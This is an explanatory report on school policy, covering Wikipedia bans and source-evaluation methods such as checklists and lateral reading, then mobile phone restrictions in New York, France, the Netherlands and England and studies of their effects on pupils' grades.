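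In January 2007 Middlebury's history department voted to bar students from citing Wikipedia, according to Jaschik's *A Stand Against Wikipedia* (2007). Lecturers had to print the policy on every syllabus, and students could not blame Wikipedia "or any similar source that may appear in the future" for their errors (The Middlebury Campus' *Academic jury still out on Wikipedia* (2011)). The department had also discussed banning students from using the site at all. Its chair, Don Wyatt, thought students would ignore such a rule and said he was "not in the business of promulgating unenforceable edicts". He also valued the bibliographies in many Wikipedia entries (History News Network's *Middlebury history department takes a stand against Wikipedia*).

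Many people missed the distinction between citing Wikipedia and using it. Waters received hate mail and fan mail, and told The Middlebury Campus that critics had portrayed him as a "dinosaur trying to kill Wikipedia".

The citation ban would not have prevented the incident that finally prompted it, because the students had memorised material from Wikipedia for an exam, not cited it. The ban also gives a student who has relied on Wikipedia for a paper a reason to leave it out of the footnotes, which makes errors harder to trace. Four years later, the college newspaper still described Wikipedia as one of the sources students used most. That was a reporter's impression, not a survey result, but it fits Wyatt's prediction about what students would do.

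In England, the examinations regulator, Ofqual, advised students on how to use Wikipedia instead of banning it. *Using sources* (2009), its booklet for students doing coursework, calls Wikipedia "an excellent starting point for research" but warns that some of its information may be completely untrue. The booklet tells students to check the facts, follow up the articles in the reference list, look at the history and discussion pages behind an entry, and never use Wikipedia as their only source.

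The Daily Telegraph reported the guide's advice under the headline "Schoolchildren told to avoid Wikipedia". Wikimedia UK (2010), the British charity that supports the encyclopedia, drafted a statement supporting the guide and quoting its actual recommendations. Much the same had happened to the Numeracy Task Force's advice on calculators in 1998. Advice reaches teachers through headlines and summaries, where "use it, but check" is easily shortened to "avoid". One person quoted in Tes' *Beware Wikipedia warns watchdog* thought most history teachers already encouraged critical use of web sources. If so, the booklet contained little that was new to them.

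Penalties backed only part of Ofqual's advice. A student who failed to acknowledge a source could face a malpractice penalty, up to disqualification. The booklet listed no penalty for failing to check a source, so a careful student had a much stronger reason to credit Wikipedia than to check its accuracy.

### The checklist method

The same booklet gave students a set of questions for judging any website: who wrote it, why, when and where, at what level, and how it could help. If they struggled to find the answers, the site might not be the best one to use. American schools and universities taught similar lists. The best known is the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose), developed by librarians at California State University, Chico. *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age* (Ziv and Bene, 2022), a survey of university advice, traces the test back to a 1978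 tool for choosing library materials.

In 2003, Justin Reich, who now studies the history of education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began teaching high school pupils to search the web. He taught them to read a site closely for citations, proper formatting and an "about" page, to prefer .org and .edu addresses to .com, and to avoid Wikipedia.

A website's owner controls nearly everything on the list, which weakens this method. Anyone can register a .org address for a fee, add references and write a reassuring "about" page. Ziv and Bene point out that misspellings and amateurish graphics cast doubt on a site in the web's early days, but these clues lost their value once anyone could cheaply build a polished site.

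Ofqual's own example depends on site owners being open about who they are. It contrasts what a research council, a climate protester's blog and a company selling carbon-neutral flights might write about global warming. A student can allow for the airline's bias because the airline gives its name. The website minimumwage.com is harder to judge. Its "about" page describes it as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization". Both were created by Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Neither site discloses this, so a student who conscientiously checks them for who wrote the material and why will be misled.

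### Lateral reading

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, of the Stanford History Education Group, wanted to know how skilled people judge websites. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), they watched 45 people evaluate live websites: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. Participants thought aloud and could go anywhere online, and the researchers repeatedly told them to do whatever they normally did.

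In one task, participants had ten minutes to compare articles on bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has at most about 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another, participants evaluated minimumwage.com. The researchers scored each person's conclusions and timed how long it took to find out who was behind the site.

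| | Fact checkers (10) | Historians (10) | Students (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the splinter group's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score on minimumwage.com, before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Average time to find the Employment Policies Institute | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Traced the site to Berman or his firm | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Fact checkers got better answers by reading less of the page. One spent eight seconds on the splinter group's site before searching for the group's name and opening its Wikipedia entry, which described the split and linked to newspaper reports. He returned to the bullying article more than a minute later and recognised that its objection to singling out any group was a way of excluding gay pupils. Wineburg and McGrew named this habit lateral reading, because the checkers opened new tabs along the top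 of the browser instead of reading down the page.

Sixty per cent of the students judged the splinter group's site the more reliable of the two, praising its bullet points, logo and lack of advertisements. Seven of the ten historians mentioned its references, generally in its favour, but two historians worked much as the fact checkers did.

The study was small, and the task resembled the fact checkers' usual work. Wineburg and McGrew also chose sites that presented themselves misleadingly, where close readers are most likely to go wrong. The study is good evidence that lateral reading works on such sites when skilled people use it, but it did not test whether a 16-year-old could learn the method.

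### Teaching it in high schools

The Stanford group then turned lateral reading into lessons and first tried six of them on 441 pupils at a West Coast school. Scores rose, but pupils' answers and talks with teachers persuaded the researchers to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues describe the revised lessons in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*. In these lessons, a teacher first judges the Against Malaria Foundation's site by surface features that might put a pupil off, such as its .com address, plain design and prominent requests for money. Pupils then search for the foundation elsewhere and learn that it is a well-respected charity. So a checklist can make pupils reject good sources as well as trust bad ones.

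The main experiment took place in spring 2019 with about 500 pupils in government classes at all six high schools of an urban district in the Midwest. Half had the usual curriculum. The other half also had six 50-minute lessons from teachers who had received training, and by the end of the term they did twice as well as before on a test of spotting dubious websites. They still earned only half the possible points, according to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*. The researchers randomly assigned whole groups, not individual pupils. The summary of *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports significant growth in the classes that had the lessons.

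Random allocation makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of historians with fact checkers. The doubling, however, is a before-and-after figure, and the team that designed the lessons also designed the test. A test at the end of term cannot show whether the skill lasted. The other pupils had ordinary government lessons, not checklist lessons, so the experiment did not directly compare the two ways of judging a website. Ziv and Bene looked for a comparable trial in which checklists had improved pupils' judgement and found none.

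Twelve years after the Middlebury vote, researchers gave pupils a test question that asked them to choose between a well-sourced Wikipedia entry and a page on a university's .edu address. The university page was a student's essay in one version and a National Rifle Association broadside in the other, and the right answer was Wikipedia. The historians' rule was still defensible, since an encyclopedia can be a poor authority on the Jesuits in Japan and still be a quick way to find out who runs an organisation. But the broader advice to avoid Wikipedia, which Reich gave his pupils, steered them away from one of the fact checkers' most useful tools.

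Universities were slow to change their advice. Ziv and Bene took a random sample of 50 leading American institutions and examined the guidance students could find on their websites between May 2019 and April 2020. Twenty offered only checklists, and 28 combined checklists with advice to look outside a site, usually without explaining when to use which. Only two consistently advised students to look outside a site first. Middlebury's page, one of the 28, opened with a form of lateral reading but also linked to the CRAAP test. A Princeton guide was based on an article from 1998.

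Officials have to lift a ban before schools can stop enforcing it, which at least makes them reconsider it, whereas an old web page of advice stays up until someone removes it. The survey could not establish how many students read these pages, but it shows how long non-binding advice can stay online after researchers have found something better.

### Reich's warning about AI guidance

In *What past education technology failures can teach us* (October 2025), Reich wrote that he and his colleagues had spent nearly two decades teaching millions of students "demonstrably ineffective ways of searching", and that the first peer-reviewed demonstration of an effective method appeared only in 2019. He thinks today's AI literacy frameworks have about as much evidence behind them as the CRAAP test had when it was new. Some have the force of law, since California began requiring AI literacy lessons by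 statute in 2024 (Dukes, Reich and Jackson, 2026, *AI Literacy Part 1 "Where Angels Fear to Tread" with Sam Wineburg*).

How much harm the checklists did is less clear than Reich's account suggests. Joel Breakstone, one of the Stanford researchers, told him on the podcast TeachLab that students often go wrong because they use the strategies they were taught. Some evidence supports this. When Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested 3,446 American high school students, 96% failed to find the fossil fuel money behind a website that denies human-caused climate change. Ziv and Bene quote one of them who trusted the site because its address ended in .org.

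But the historians in the 2017 study made the same mistakes. The youngest was 39, so they had almost certainly left school before schools taught web checklists. People judge pages by their looks without being taught to, and the checklists probably reinforced that habit more than they created it. The greater harm was that the checklists took time from other lessons. Less than six hours of teaching doubled scores in the 2019 experiment, and pupils who spent those hours on the CRAAP test missed that gain. No study has measured the total loss.

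Better advice was partly available while schools were teaching the checklists. Marc Meola, a librarian whom Ziv and Bene quote, argued in 2004 that checklists rested on "faulty assumptions" about the web. By 2010 several studies had shown that students judged websites badly, and one that observed more than a hundred college students found that they mostly relied on Google's ranking to judge credibility. Ofqual's booklet recommended the better method, leaving the page to check other sources, but only for Wikipedia, which Ofqual distrusted. It advised students to find the articles that Wikipedia referenced, but to evaluate other websites by staying on the page and answering questions.

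Fact checkers, meanwhile, were already reading laterally in their work. Wineburg and McGrew learned the method by watching 45 people for about 45 minutes each, a study small enough that researchers could have done it years earlier. They might not have found quite the same thing in 2003, because lateral reading works only if there are good sources to turn to, and the Wikipedia entry that helped the fact checker rested on reports from 2005 onwards. Reich's criticism therefore applies more fairly to the advice of the 2010s than to the advice he gave as a new teacher. A checklist was a reasonable guess in 2003, but hardly anyone tested it over the following decade, and that was the serious mistake.

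Reich's advice on AI is to treat every framework as a best guess and test it locally. He suggests that teachers keep lab reports from about 2022, before pupils had chatbots, and compare them with reports written under a new AI policy. This takes little time or money, but it has the same flaw as a test that allows calculators. Reports written with a chatbot may improve because the chatbot writes good reports. To find out whether pupils have learned more, a teacher would also have to set them some work without it.

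## Mobile phones: two legal bans, a voluntary agreement and England's guidance

A school's network filter can't block content on a phone that has its own internet connection. To keep phones out of lessons, schools had to control something that belonged to the pupil and that many parents wanted their child to carry. New York City, France, the Netherlands and England have all tried to restrict phones in schools since the mid-2000s, through measures ranging from a city regulation to an Act of Parliament. People in all four places had similar fears that phones would distract pupils and make bullying easier. The evidence is mixed on whether restrictions raise grades or improve wellbeing, but they are unlikely to do either if pupils ignore them.

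### New York City's first ban and its replacement

From the mid-2000s, under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, New York City forbade pupils to bring mobile phones and other electronic devices to school. This unusually strict rule came from the school system, not a legislature. The city never enforced it consistently, according to Matthews and Lemire's 2015 Associated Press report, *NYC to lift ban on student cellphones in schools*.

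Enforcement depended on whether a school had metal detectors. Almost 90 school buildings had them, most in low-income areas, and pupils there could not easily bring in a phone. Elsewhere, principals often ignored the rule, according to WNYC's *De Blasio Lifts Cell Phone Ban; Lets Schools Set New Tech Policies* (2015). Dante de Blasio, the son of Bloomberg's successor, quietly took a phone to class at the elite Brooklyn Tech high school (Zimmer and Tcholakian, *City Lifts Cellphone Ban for 1.1M Public School Students*, 2015).

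Pupils at schools with metal detectors still wanted a phone for the journey home, so vans parked nearby to store them. Techdirt's *New York City Backs Off School Cell Phone Ban* (2015) gives the price as $1 a day, which comes to about $180 over a school year. The pupils who paid were therefore mainly in poorer areas, while pupils elsewhere broke the ban without paying. The NYCLU, New York's civil liberties union, added that phones had caused needless confrontations between children and the police staff in their schools.

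Bill de Blasio ended the ban on 2 March 2015, as he had promised in his 2013 campaign. The city's reasons were contact between parents and children, safety and equal treatment of schools (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor de Blasio and Chancellor Fariña to Lift School Cell Phone Ban*, 2015). Principals then wrote their own rules after consulting parents and teachers. They could allow phones at lunch or in certain areas, or have pupils keep them in their backpacks during lessons (CBS News, *Student Cellphone Ban In NYC Public Schools Lifted*). The new regulation, A-413, left confiscation and storage to each school's policy (New York City Department of Education, *Cell Phone and Other Electronic Devices in Schools*, 2015).

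The first day without a ban changed little for most pupils, because they already had their phones with them. Access changed much only in the buildings with metal detectors. The reversal is therefore poor evidence about whether phones distract pupils. The city's stated reasons were about families and fairness, and many schools had stopped enforcing the ban long before it ended.

Ten years later the city banned phones again, this time to comply with a state law. Since the 2025–26 school year, it has barred pupils from using personal internet-enabled devices, including phones, laptops, tablets and music players, during the school day (New York City Public Schools' *Cell Phone and Electronic Device Policy*). The city put the ban into regulation A-413, which in 2015 had left phone policy to principals.

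The second ban should be easier to sustain. It restricts use during the school day, so it addresses parents' objection that children need phones on the way to and from school. A future mayor also cannot drop it, as de Blasio dropped Bloomberg's, because only the state can change the law. A good test will be whether Brooklyn Tech enforces it as strictly as the schools with metal detectors do.

### France's laws and "phone on pause"

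The French parliament first restricted phones in schools in 2010. The law banned pupils in nursery schools, primary schools and collèges (for ages 11 to about 15) from using phones during any teaching activity. Outside lessons, the ban applied only in places named in the school's rules. In 2018 parliament reversed this default for the same schools, banning pupils from using phones anywhere on site unless the school's rules expressly allowed it, for instance for teaching. Lycées, the upper secondary schools, could decide whether to have a ban.

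Both laws banned pupils from using phones but not from carrying them, so enforcement depended on teachers noticing when a pupil took one out.

There is little good evidence of how well schools enforced the 2018 law. In the 2025–26 parliamentary session, a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, asked the education minister in committee how many schools really applied the ban and whether pupils' attention had improved. It is odd that a member still had to ask this after seven years, though the question does not prove that schools were ignoring the law.

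In September 2024 the government began a trial of a "digital break" in collèges that volunteered, to ensure that pupils were actually separated from their phones for the whole school day. This suggests that it doubted the 2018 law was keeping phones out of use, since it would otherwise have had little reason to run the trial.

Each volunteer school chose its own arrangements, and its local authority could pay for them. A written answer to the Assemblée nationale put the number taking part at more than 110 collèges and 32,800 pupils, while Ferrand (2025), in *Interdiction du téléphone au collège*, counted 180 collèges and 50,000 pupils. The ministry evaluated the trial in January 2025, after only four months. *Promouvoir un numérique raisonné à l'École* (Éduscol, 2025), the ministry's guide for schools, describes the results as positive. But schools that volunteer for a scheme tend to expect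 it to work, and the evaluation drew on their own opinions.

In April 2025 the education minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced that all collèges would follow from September. Pupils would have to leave their phones at home or in lockers during school hours. Ferrand reported that teachers and parents thought the idea sounded better than it was.

Most heads did not apply the scheme, at least at first. On 12 September 2025 the headteachers' union SNPDEN-UNSA presented a survey in which 8.5% of schools had applied it, by then under the name "Portable en pause" (phone on pause), and 67% of heads did not intend to. The union's general secretary, Bruno Bobkiewicz, said the scheme was not urgent (VousNousIls' *Portable en pause* (2025)).

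The 8.5% figure is easy to misread. The survey came less than two weeks into the school year, and the union behind it was unenthusiastic about the policy. It also covered the storage scheme, not the 2018 ban, and a school could ban phone use without buying lockers. The 67% is harder to discount because it describes heads' plans rather than their progress.

The ministry kept the policy but allowed it to start late. Its Éduscol leaflet, *Portable en pause*, dates the scheme in collèges from December 2025, three months after Borne's deadline, and in lycées from September 2026. Schools choose between pouches, shared boxes, lockers and other methods, and write their choice into their rules. In January 2026 Édouard Geffray, by then education minister, defended the policy in an interview with Bescond and Legrand (2026), *Le temps de l'école, ce n'est pas le temps du téléphone*, saying that school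 time "is not phone time". He also presented his programme for the year as giving more freedom to people working in schools.

France has never reversed its phone laws and has extended them twice. Yet two-thirds of the heads in the survey said they would not do what the minister had announced, even though France runs its schools centrally. A minister can require phones to be kept in lockers, but someone has to buy the lockers, and staff have to find time every morning to fill them.

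### The Netherlands' voluntary agreement

The Dutch government chose an agreement instead of a law. In July 2023 the education ministry, OCW, settled the terms with eight organisations representing school boards, particular types of school, parents, pupils and teachers, including three teachers' unions. The agreement follows the principle "no, unless", meaning that phones and other devices do not belong in the classroom unless a lesson's aims call for them (OCW, 2023). Schools may make exceptions for pupils who need a phone for health or safety.

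According to DutchNews (2023), the ministry justified the rule on the grounds that phones harm pupils' results. The agreement also recognised that devices could enrich a lesson when teachers planned their use well.

The agreement covered only lessons, so each school decided its own rules for breaks and corridors. Schools also wrote their own policies in consultation with teachers, parents and pupils, and the ministry offered practical advice. Secondary schools had until 1 January 2024 to put a policy in place, and primary and special schools joined in the 2024–25 school year (OCW's *Brief van de minister voor Primair en Voortgezet Onderwijs* (2023)).

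The signatories also agreed to survey schools before the start and again afterwards, and to use the second survey to decide whether the Netherlands needed a law or a different agreement. Schools therefore knew that the ministry would check on them and might legislate.

#### What schools reported

The research organisations Kohnstamm Instituut and Oberon carried out both surveys. *Monitoring landelijke afspraak mobiele telefoons en andere devices in de klas* (Carrión Braakman, Krepel and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which 317 secondary schools answered in October and November 2024. The person responsible for the phone policy, usually a head or team leader, filled in the questionnaire.

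Of these schools, 98.6% were enforcing a policy. In 57.6%, pupils had to leave their phones at home or in a locker; in 20.3%, they handed them in at the start of each lesson; and in 13.8%, they could keep a phone as long as nobody could see it. Most schools therefore went further than the agreement, which covered only lessons. In total, 83.3% reported that pupils were using phones and other devices less, or much less, for purposes unrelated to learning.

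| Secondary schools' answers | Late 2023, before the start | Autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and device use unrelated to learning is a problem here | 62.5% | 28.8% |
| Positive effect on concentration | – | 74.9% |
| Positive effect on wellbeing and the school or classroom climate | 71.7% expected one | 58.7% saw one |
| Positive effect on pupils' results | 68.6% expected one | 27.7% saw one |

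The last row makes the others more believable, because schools that only wanted to praise their own policy could have reported the better results they had expected. Most instead said the effect was neutral or that they could not judge it. No school reported a negative effect on concentration or results. Still, these are the opinions of the people who ran the policy. Schools without a policy may also have been less likely to answer, and the organisations that had signed the agreement sat on the evaluation's advisory group.

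Pupils described a smaller change. In a group interview, they said that many pupils keep their phones in their bags and use them when the teacher is not looking. Only three pupils took part, all from the most academic track, so their account is not enough to correct the 83.3% figure. But some staff also knew that many phones never reached a locker, and did not mind as long as the phones stayed out of sight.

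#### How much the agreement changed

In the first survey, 63.1% of secondary schools said they already had a policy in line with the agreement before the ministry announced it in July 2023. By the end of that year, before the agreement took effect, the share was 80.4%. More than 90% of the remaining schools were planning such a policy, according to a February 2024 letter to parliament from OCW. On these figures, the agreement mostly confirmed what schools were already doing.

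The second survey suggests the opposite. Only 38.2% of schools said their current policy had started before January 2024, and 22.5% had introduced it as late as autumn 2024. Carrión Braakman and colleagues found this surprising and did not resolve it. The two surveys did not reach exactly the same schools, and some schools may have replaced a loose rule with a stricter one and reported the later date. If so, the agreement did change policy, by tightening existing rules.

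Teachers and support staff said that, before 2023, some schools had worried that a strict phone rule would put off applicants, since families could choose a more relaxed school nearby. Once nearly every school had a rule, that risk disappeared and pupils were more willing to accept the rules. Staff called the agreement "a little push in the back", and 58% of schools said it had been useful leverage when they introduced or enforced their own policy. These benefits did not require a legal penalty, but they did require many schools to act together, which no school could arrange alone.

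#### Enforcement and displacement

Of the schools, 48.8% had little or no trouble enforcing their policy and 39.3% had some. The most common obstacle was inconsistency among staff. If a few teachers allowed phones, pupils argued with those who did not. Some teachers let a pupil put a phone back in their bag because sending the pupil to reception would disrupt the lesson more. Managers at two schools gave a prize to the member of staff who had confiscated the most phones, which teachers there considered very effective. Some pupils began to bring a second phone to hand over.

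Some of the distraction moved to other screens. About half of the schools did not apply their phone rules to other devices, and some staff noticed more pupils using social media on laptops. When schools blocked websites on their wifi, pupils got round the block by using a phone as a hotspot. Some staff and pupils noticed more physical bullying and disruption, although more schools volunteered that social contact had improved.

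About half of the schools (51.3%) were satisfied with the agreement, 30.2% wanted a national ban, and 9.5% thought the agreement had been unnecessary. Staff in the group interviews preferred an agreement to a law, partly because they doubted that the government could enforce a law. Practical schools, which teach pupils with learning difficulties, particularly valued the freedom the agreement gave them, because some of their pupils use a phone at break to calm down.

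Primary schools had little to change. Kohnstamm Instituut's *Monitoringsonderzoek Landelijke afspraak mobiele telefoons en andere devices* (2025), a two-page summary, reports that 89% had a policy but few pupils had ever taken a phone into class. Most schools saw no effect on concentration or results.

In July 2025 the state secretary for schools, Mariëlle Paul, praised the "wonderful positive effects". The Japan Times called the agreement a ban, although the evaluation stresses that it is not a legal one. The newspaper also reported that nearly two-thirds of schools had seen a better social climate and a third had seen better results, rounding up from 59% and 28%. In 2024 OCW had promised to consider in summer 2025 whether further measures were needed, but by then schools had largely complied without any.

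### England's guidance becomes law

English ministers announced in 2023 that they would ban phones in schools, according to the charity Contact's *Schools phone guidance highlights reasonable adjustment duties* (2026), but the guidance they issued was non-statutory. The Department for Education's *Mobile phones in schools* (2024), published on 19 February, explained how schools could prohibit phones throughout the day. It also allowed a "not seen, not heard" policy, under which pupils keep their phones in their bags but must not use them.

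The Department for Education published firmer guidance in January 2026 and advised schools to start using it in April. *Mobile phones in schools* (2026), as updated that February, stated that all schools should be free of mobile phones "by default", with anything else "by exception only", during breaks and lunchtimes as well as lessons. Heads could still choose the method, and the department described schools that used lockers or collected phones in the morning. Exceptions could cover pupils with diabetes who monitor their blood sugar through a phone, and sixth-formers might have access at certain times, away from younger pupils.

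#### Ofsted's mistake about the guidance

On 23 January 2026 Ofsted wrongly told schools that the department had made the guidance statutory. A month later the department's page still described it as non-statutory. The solicitors Irwin Mitchell told schools in *New government guidance on mobile phones in schools* (2026) that a consultation would explore whether to create a legal duty. Northumberland Education told them in *DfE publishes additional mobile phone guidance for schools* (2026) that there was "no new compliance requirement". Ofsted, which inspects schools, had made the guidance sound stricter than it was, as newspapers had earlier done with official advice on Wikipedia.

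The rest of the post, Ofsted's *What the government's updated guidance on mobile phones means for school inspections* (2026), probably mattered more to heads than the word "statutory". Inspectors would ask about a school's phone policy, whether staff and pupils understood it and how consistently they followed it. A school could choose not to follow the guidance, but inspectors would then look for signs that phones were disrupting lessons, affecting pupils' concentration, contributing to bullying or harming their mental health. If they found even one, the school would probably fall short of the expected standard for attendance and behaviour. Inspections therefore gave schools a reason to follow the guidance five months before it had any legal force.

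Parliament then gave the guidance legal force. On 20 April 2026 the government announced that it would amend a bill already before parliament, and a minister promised a "clear legal requirement for schools" (Wrigleys' *Mobile phones in schools guidance to become statutory* (2026)). Under the *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, those responsible for a school in England must have regard to official guidance on phones. If a governing body's guidance on behaviour conflicts with the official guidance, the head no longer has to take account of the conflicting part.

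The duty took effect on 29 June, and schools were to begin following the guidance on 1 September (The Key's *Managing mobile phones in school* (2026)). The guidance is now statutory, but it is not an outright ban. The lawyer Wood (2026), in *KCSiE 2026*, noted that its wording did not change substantively when it became statutory. A researcher could in principle compare the same advice with and without a legal duty, but inspectors had already begun checking, so it would be hard to separate the Act's effect from Ofsted's.

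#### Whether the 2024 guidance changed schools' policies

The Department for Education's leaflet for parents, *Communicating your policy for prohibiting the use of mobile phones in schools* (2026), cites research by the Children's Commissioner showing that 99.8% of primary schools and 90% of secondary schools already restricted phones. The commissioner, an official who represents children's interests, published that survey in April 2025, more than a year after the first guidance, so schools may have introduced the restrictions because of the guidance or before it.

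The second explanation is more likely for most schools. Ofsted wrote in January 2026 that its inspections had found many schools had "already banned" phones, and the heads' associations have repeatedly said the same. Neither gives dates, and the associations have an interest in arguing that new rules are unnecessary. But the guidance is unlikely to have produced a figure as high as 90%, because schools could ignore it and many could follow it without changing anything. The figure for primary schools is even weaker evidence of the guidance's effect, since Dutch primary schools had few phones in class even before their agreement. The guidance may have persuaded some of the remaining secondary schools to adopt or tighten a rule. To measure that, the department would have needed to survey schools' policies before February 2024 and again afterwards, as the Dutch did.

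Policies restricting phones at nine in ten secondary schools had not produced the phone-free classrooms that ministers wanted. In the National Behaviour Survey for 2024–25, 58% of secondary pupils, and 65% of 14- to 16-year-olds, reported that others were using phones without permission in at least some lessons. This is a low threshold, because one pupil using a phone in one lesson a week would count. The figures also cannot show whether use had fallen since 2024.

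#### Why ministers hardened the guidance again

In November 2026, ten weeks after the new statutory guidance came into use, the education secretary, Lucy Powell, announced that ministers would replace it. Under the replacement, schools should go beyond "not seen, not heard" and keep phones "inaccessible" all day from September 2027. Whittaker (2026), in *Ministers to change mobile phones in schools guidance..again*, pointed out that the department had published no wording and that the new policy would discourage "not seen, not heard" without fully banning it. The opposition's education spokeswoman, Laura Trott, nevertheless welcomed the change as an agreement to "properly ban smartphones in schools".

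The strongest reason the department gave was that only 16% of secondary pupils say phone rules are followed all the time (Self, 2026, *Schools told to keep phones ‘inaccessible’ all day under strengthened guidance*). If a phone in a bag is too tempting, a stricter rule about using it will not help much, and the school has to put the phone out of reach. The Dutch pupils' comments support that reasoning.

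The department's other reasons were mostly about life outside school. It cited a poll in which 40% of 9- to 16-year-olds passed up offline activities to be online, and an official review in which pupils described scrolling until 3 a.m. Locking phones in pouches at school does not stop pupils using them at home. The department also cited falling international test results and a possible link with "digital distraction". This is closer to the policy's purpose but, on its own, is weak evidence for one storage method over another.

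Self also quoted Caty Reid, the head of Clayton Hall Academy, whose younger pupils lock their phones in pouches when they arrive. She reported more conversation, better engagement in lessons and improved attendance. The pouches may well have caused these improvements, but an education department will naturally choose its examples from schools where a policy has gone well.

The unions objected to the cost. Paul Whiteman of the school leaders' union NAHT warned that schools would need more funding for the tougher measures, and Pepe Di'Iasio of the Association of School and College Leaders said that pouches or secure storage for every pupil would be very expensive (Greensheets' *Calls for funding, as government strengthens mobile phone guidance again* (2026)). The French scheme had already run into trouble over cost. Di'Iasio also complained that successive governments had spent considerable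 time revising guidance for schools that already had effective policies. The survey of pupils suggests that schools did have policies, but that these were less effective than he claimed.

### Comparing compliance

The compliance figures for the four systems measure different things. Reporters described uneven enforcement in New York, and a headteachers' union measured the slow start in France. Dutch policy leads judged their own schools, while pupils in England reported what they saw in lessons. The Dutch and English evidence suggests that pupils notice more phone use than the adults who run the policy. The Dutch agreement has the best reported compliance of the four, but it also had the easiest start, because most secondary schools already saw phones as a problem and many had acted.

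| System | Instrument | Date | Compliance | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | School-system ban on bringing phones; later a state law and city rule against using them in the school day | Mid-2000s to March 2015; from 2025–26 | First ban strict in 80 to 90 buildings with metal detectors, often ignored elsewhere | First ban lifted in 2015; a different ban followed ten years later |
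| France | Laws against use in lessons, then anywhere on site up to the end of collège | 2010 and 2018 | No reliable count of schools that enforce the 2018 law | None; parliament widened the first law |
| France | "Phone on pause" storage scheme | Collèges from December 2025, lycées from September 2026 | 8.5% of schools in early September 2025; 67% of heads did not plan to apply it | None, but it started three months late |
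| Netherlands | Voluntary national agreement for lessons | January 2024; primary and special schools from 2024–25 | 98.6% of secondary schools enforce a policy; 83.3% report less use | None |
| England | Non-statutory guidance, then statutory guidance | February 2024, firmer in January 2026; statutory from 29 June 2026 | 90% of secondary schools had limits; 58% of their pupils saw unauthorised use in some lessons | None; stricter text due in September 2027 |

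## What studies of school phone bans found

Schools that lock phones away reduce phone use. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studied American schools that bought lockable pouches, which pupils carry but cannot open until the end of the day. Teachers' estimates of the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% before the pouches arrived to 13% afterwards. Whether this helps pupils depends on which fears about phones are right. People worry that phones distract pupils and lower their grades, encourage bullying and disorder, and damage mental health. A ban could ease one of these problems without affecting the others.

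### Two ways of comparing schools

Researchers can rarely assign phone rules at random, because schools and governments set their own. Some therefore compare schools with and without a ban at a single point in time. Others follow the same schools from before a ban to after it, then subtract the change over the same years in schools without one. Economists call this second method a difference-in-differences design.

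The two methods can give different answers about the same ban. Suppose pupils at one school average 45 marks, the school bans phones, and the average rises to 50. A neighbouring school allows phones and stays at 50 throughout. A researcher who compares the two schools only after the ban will find no difference and may conclude that the ban did nothing. With the earlier records, the researcher would also see the first school's five-mark gain.

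Schools that adopt strict rules often start out in a worse position. In the American study, schools that bought pouches had average test scores about half a standard deviation (measured across schools) below other schools' several years before they bought them. A simple comparison would have made the pouches appear to cause that gap.

Following schools over time removes fixed differences of this kind, but researchers can mistake the effects of another change in the same year, such as a new head, for effects of the ban. This method also needs past data. Exam results go back years, but few schools have old records of how well their pupils slept.

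### Distraction and grades

The best-known result comes from England. In *Ill Communication* (2015), Beland and Murphy combined a survey of 91 secondary schools in four cities with pupils' exam records from 2001 to 2011. They counted a school as having a ban if pupils had to leave phones at home or hand them in each morning. After a ban, GCSE scores rose by 0.064 standard deviations relative to schools without one. The published article (2016) gives the average as about 0.07 standard deviations.

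If 200 pupils from schools without a ban were ranked by total GCSE score, a gain of 0.064 SD would move the pupil in 100th place up to about 95th, provided nobody else's score changed. Beland and Murphy also found that a ban raised the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above, including English and maths, by two percentage points from a base of 38%. That is four more pupils in a year group of 200. They compared the overall gain to an extra hour of school a week. No parent could detect it in one child's results, but it would be worth having across a country because a ban costs much less than an extra hour of teaching a week.

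Two checks give the result some support. The researchers found no rise in scores when they reran the analysis as if each ban had started two years early, and schools whose heads reported poor compliance saw no significant gain. But only 21% of the schools they approached took part, and heads had to remember when their rules had changed. Most of the bans date from 2005 to 2010, when few pupils had smartphones.

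Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) then studied 1,086 Swedish schools and found no effect on performance. They could "reject even small-sized gains", according to FORRT's *Ill Communication*, a database entry that lists their work as a failed replication. Their data were school averages, so they could not check whether weaker pupils had gained, as they had in England. That may explain part of the disagreement but not all of it, because the English gain also appeared in the average.

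Norwegian schools set their own phone rules during the 2010s. For *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health*, Abrahamsson (2024) surveyed schools about when they had set theirs and linked the answers of 477 middle schools (pupils aged about 13 to 16) to national registers. For all pupils together, a ban had no effect on overall grades. Girls who had spent all three years under a ban had overall grades 0.08 SD higher and scored up to 0.22 SD higher in externally marked maths exams, but their Norwegian and English exam results did not change.

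Florida's 2023 law took effect everywhere at once, leaving no schools without a ban for comparison. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) instead used phone location data from one of the ten largest US school districts to compare the third of schools with the most pupil phone activity before the ban with the third that had the least. In the second year, test scores had risen 0.6 percentiles more in the high-use schools, or about 0.015 SD for a pupil near the middle of the distribution, and 1.1 percentiles more on the spring tests. Because the ban applied to the low-use schools too, the true effect is probably somewhat larger. Pupils in high-use middle and high schools also had fewer unexcused absences, which could account for nearly half of their gain, so better concentration may not explain all of it.

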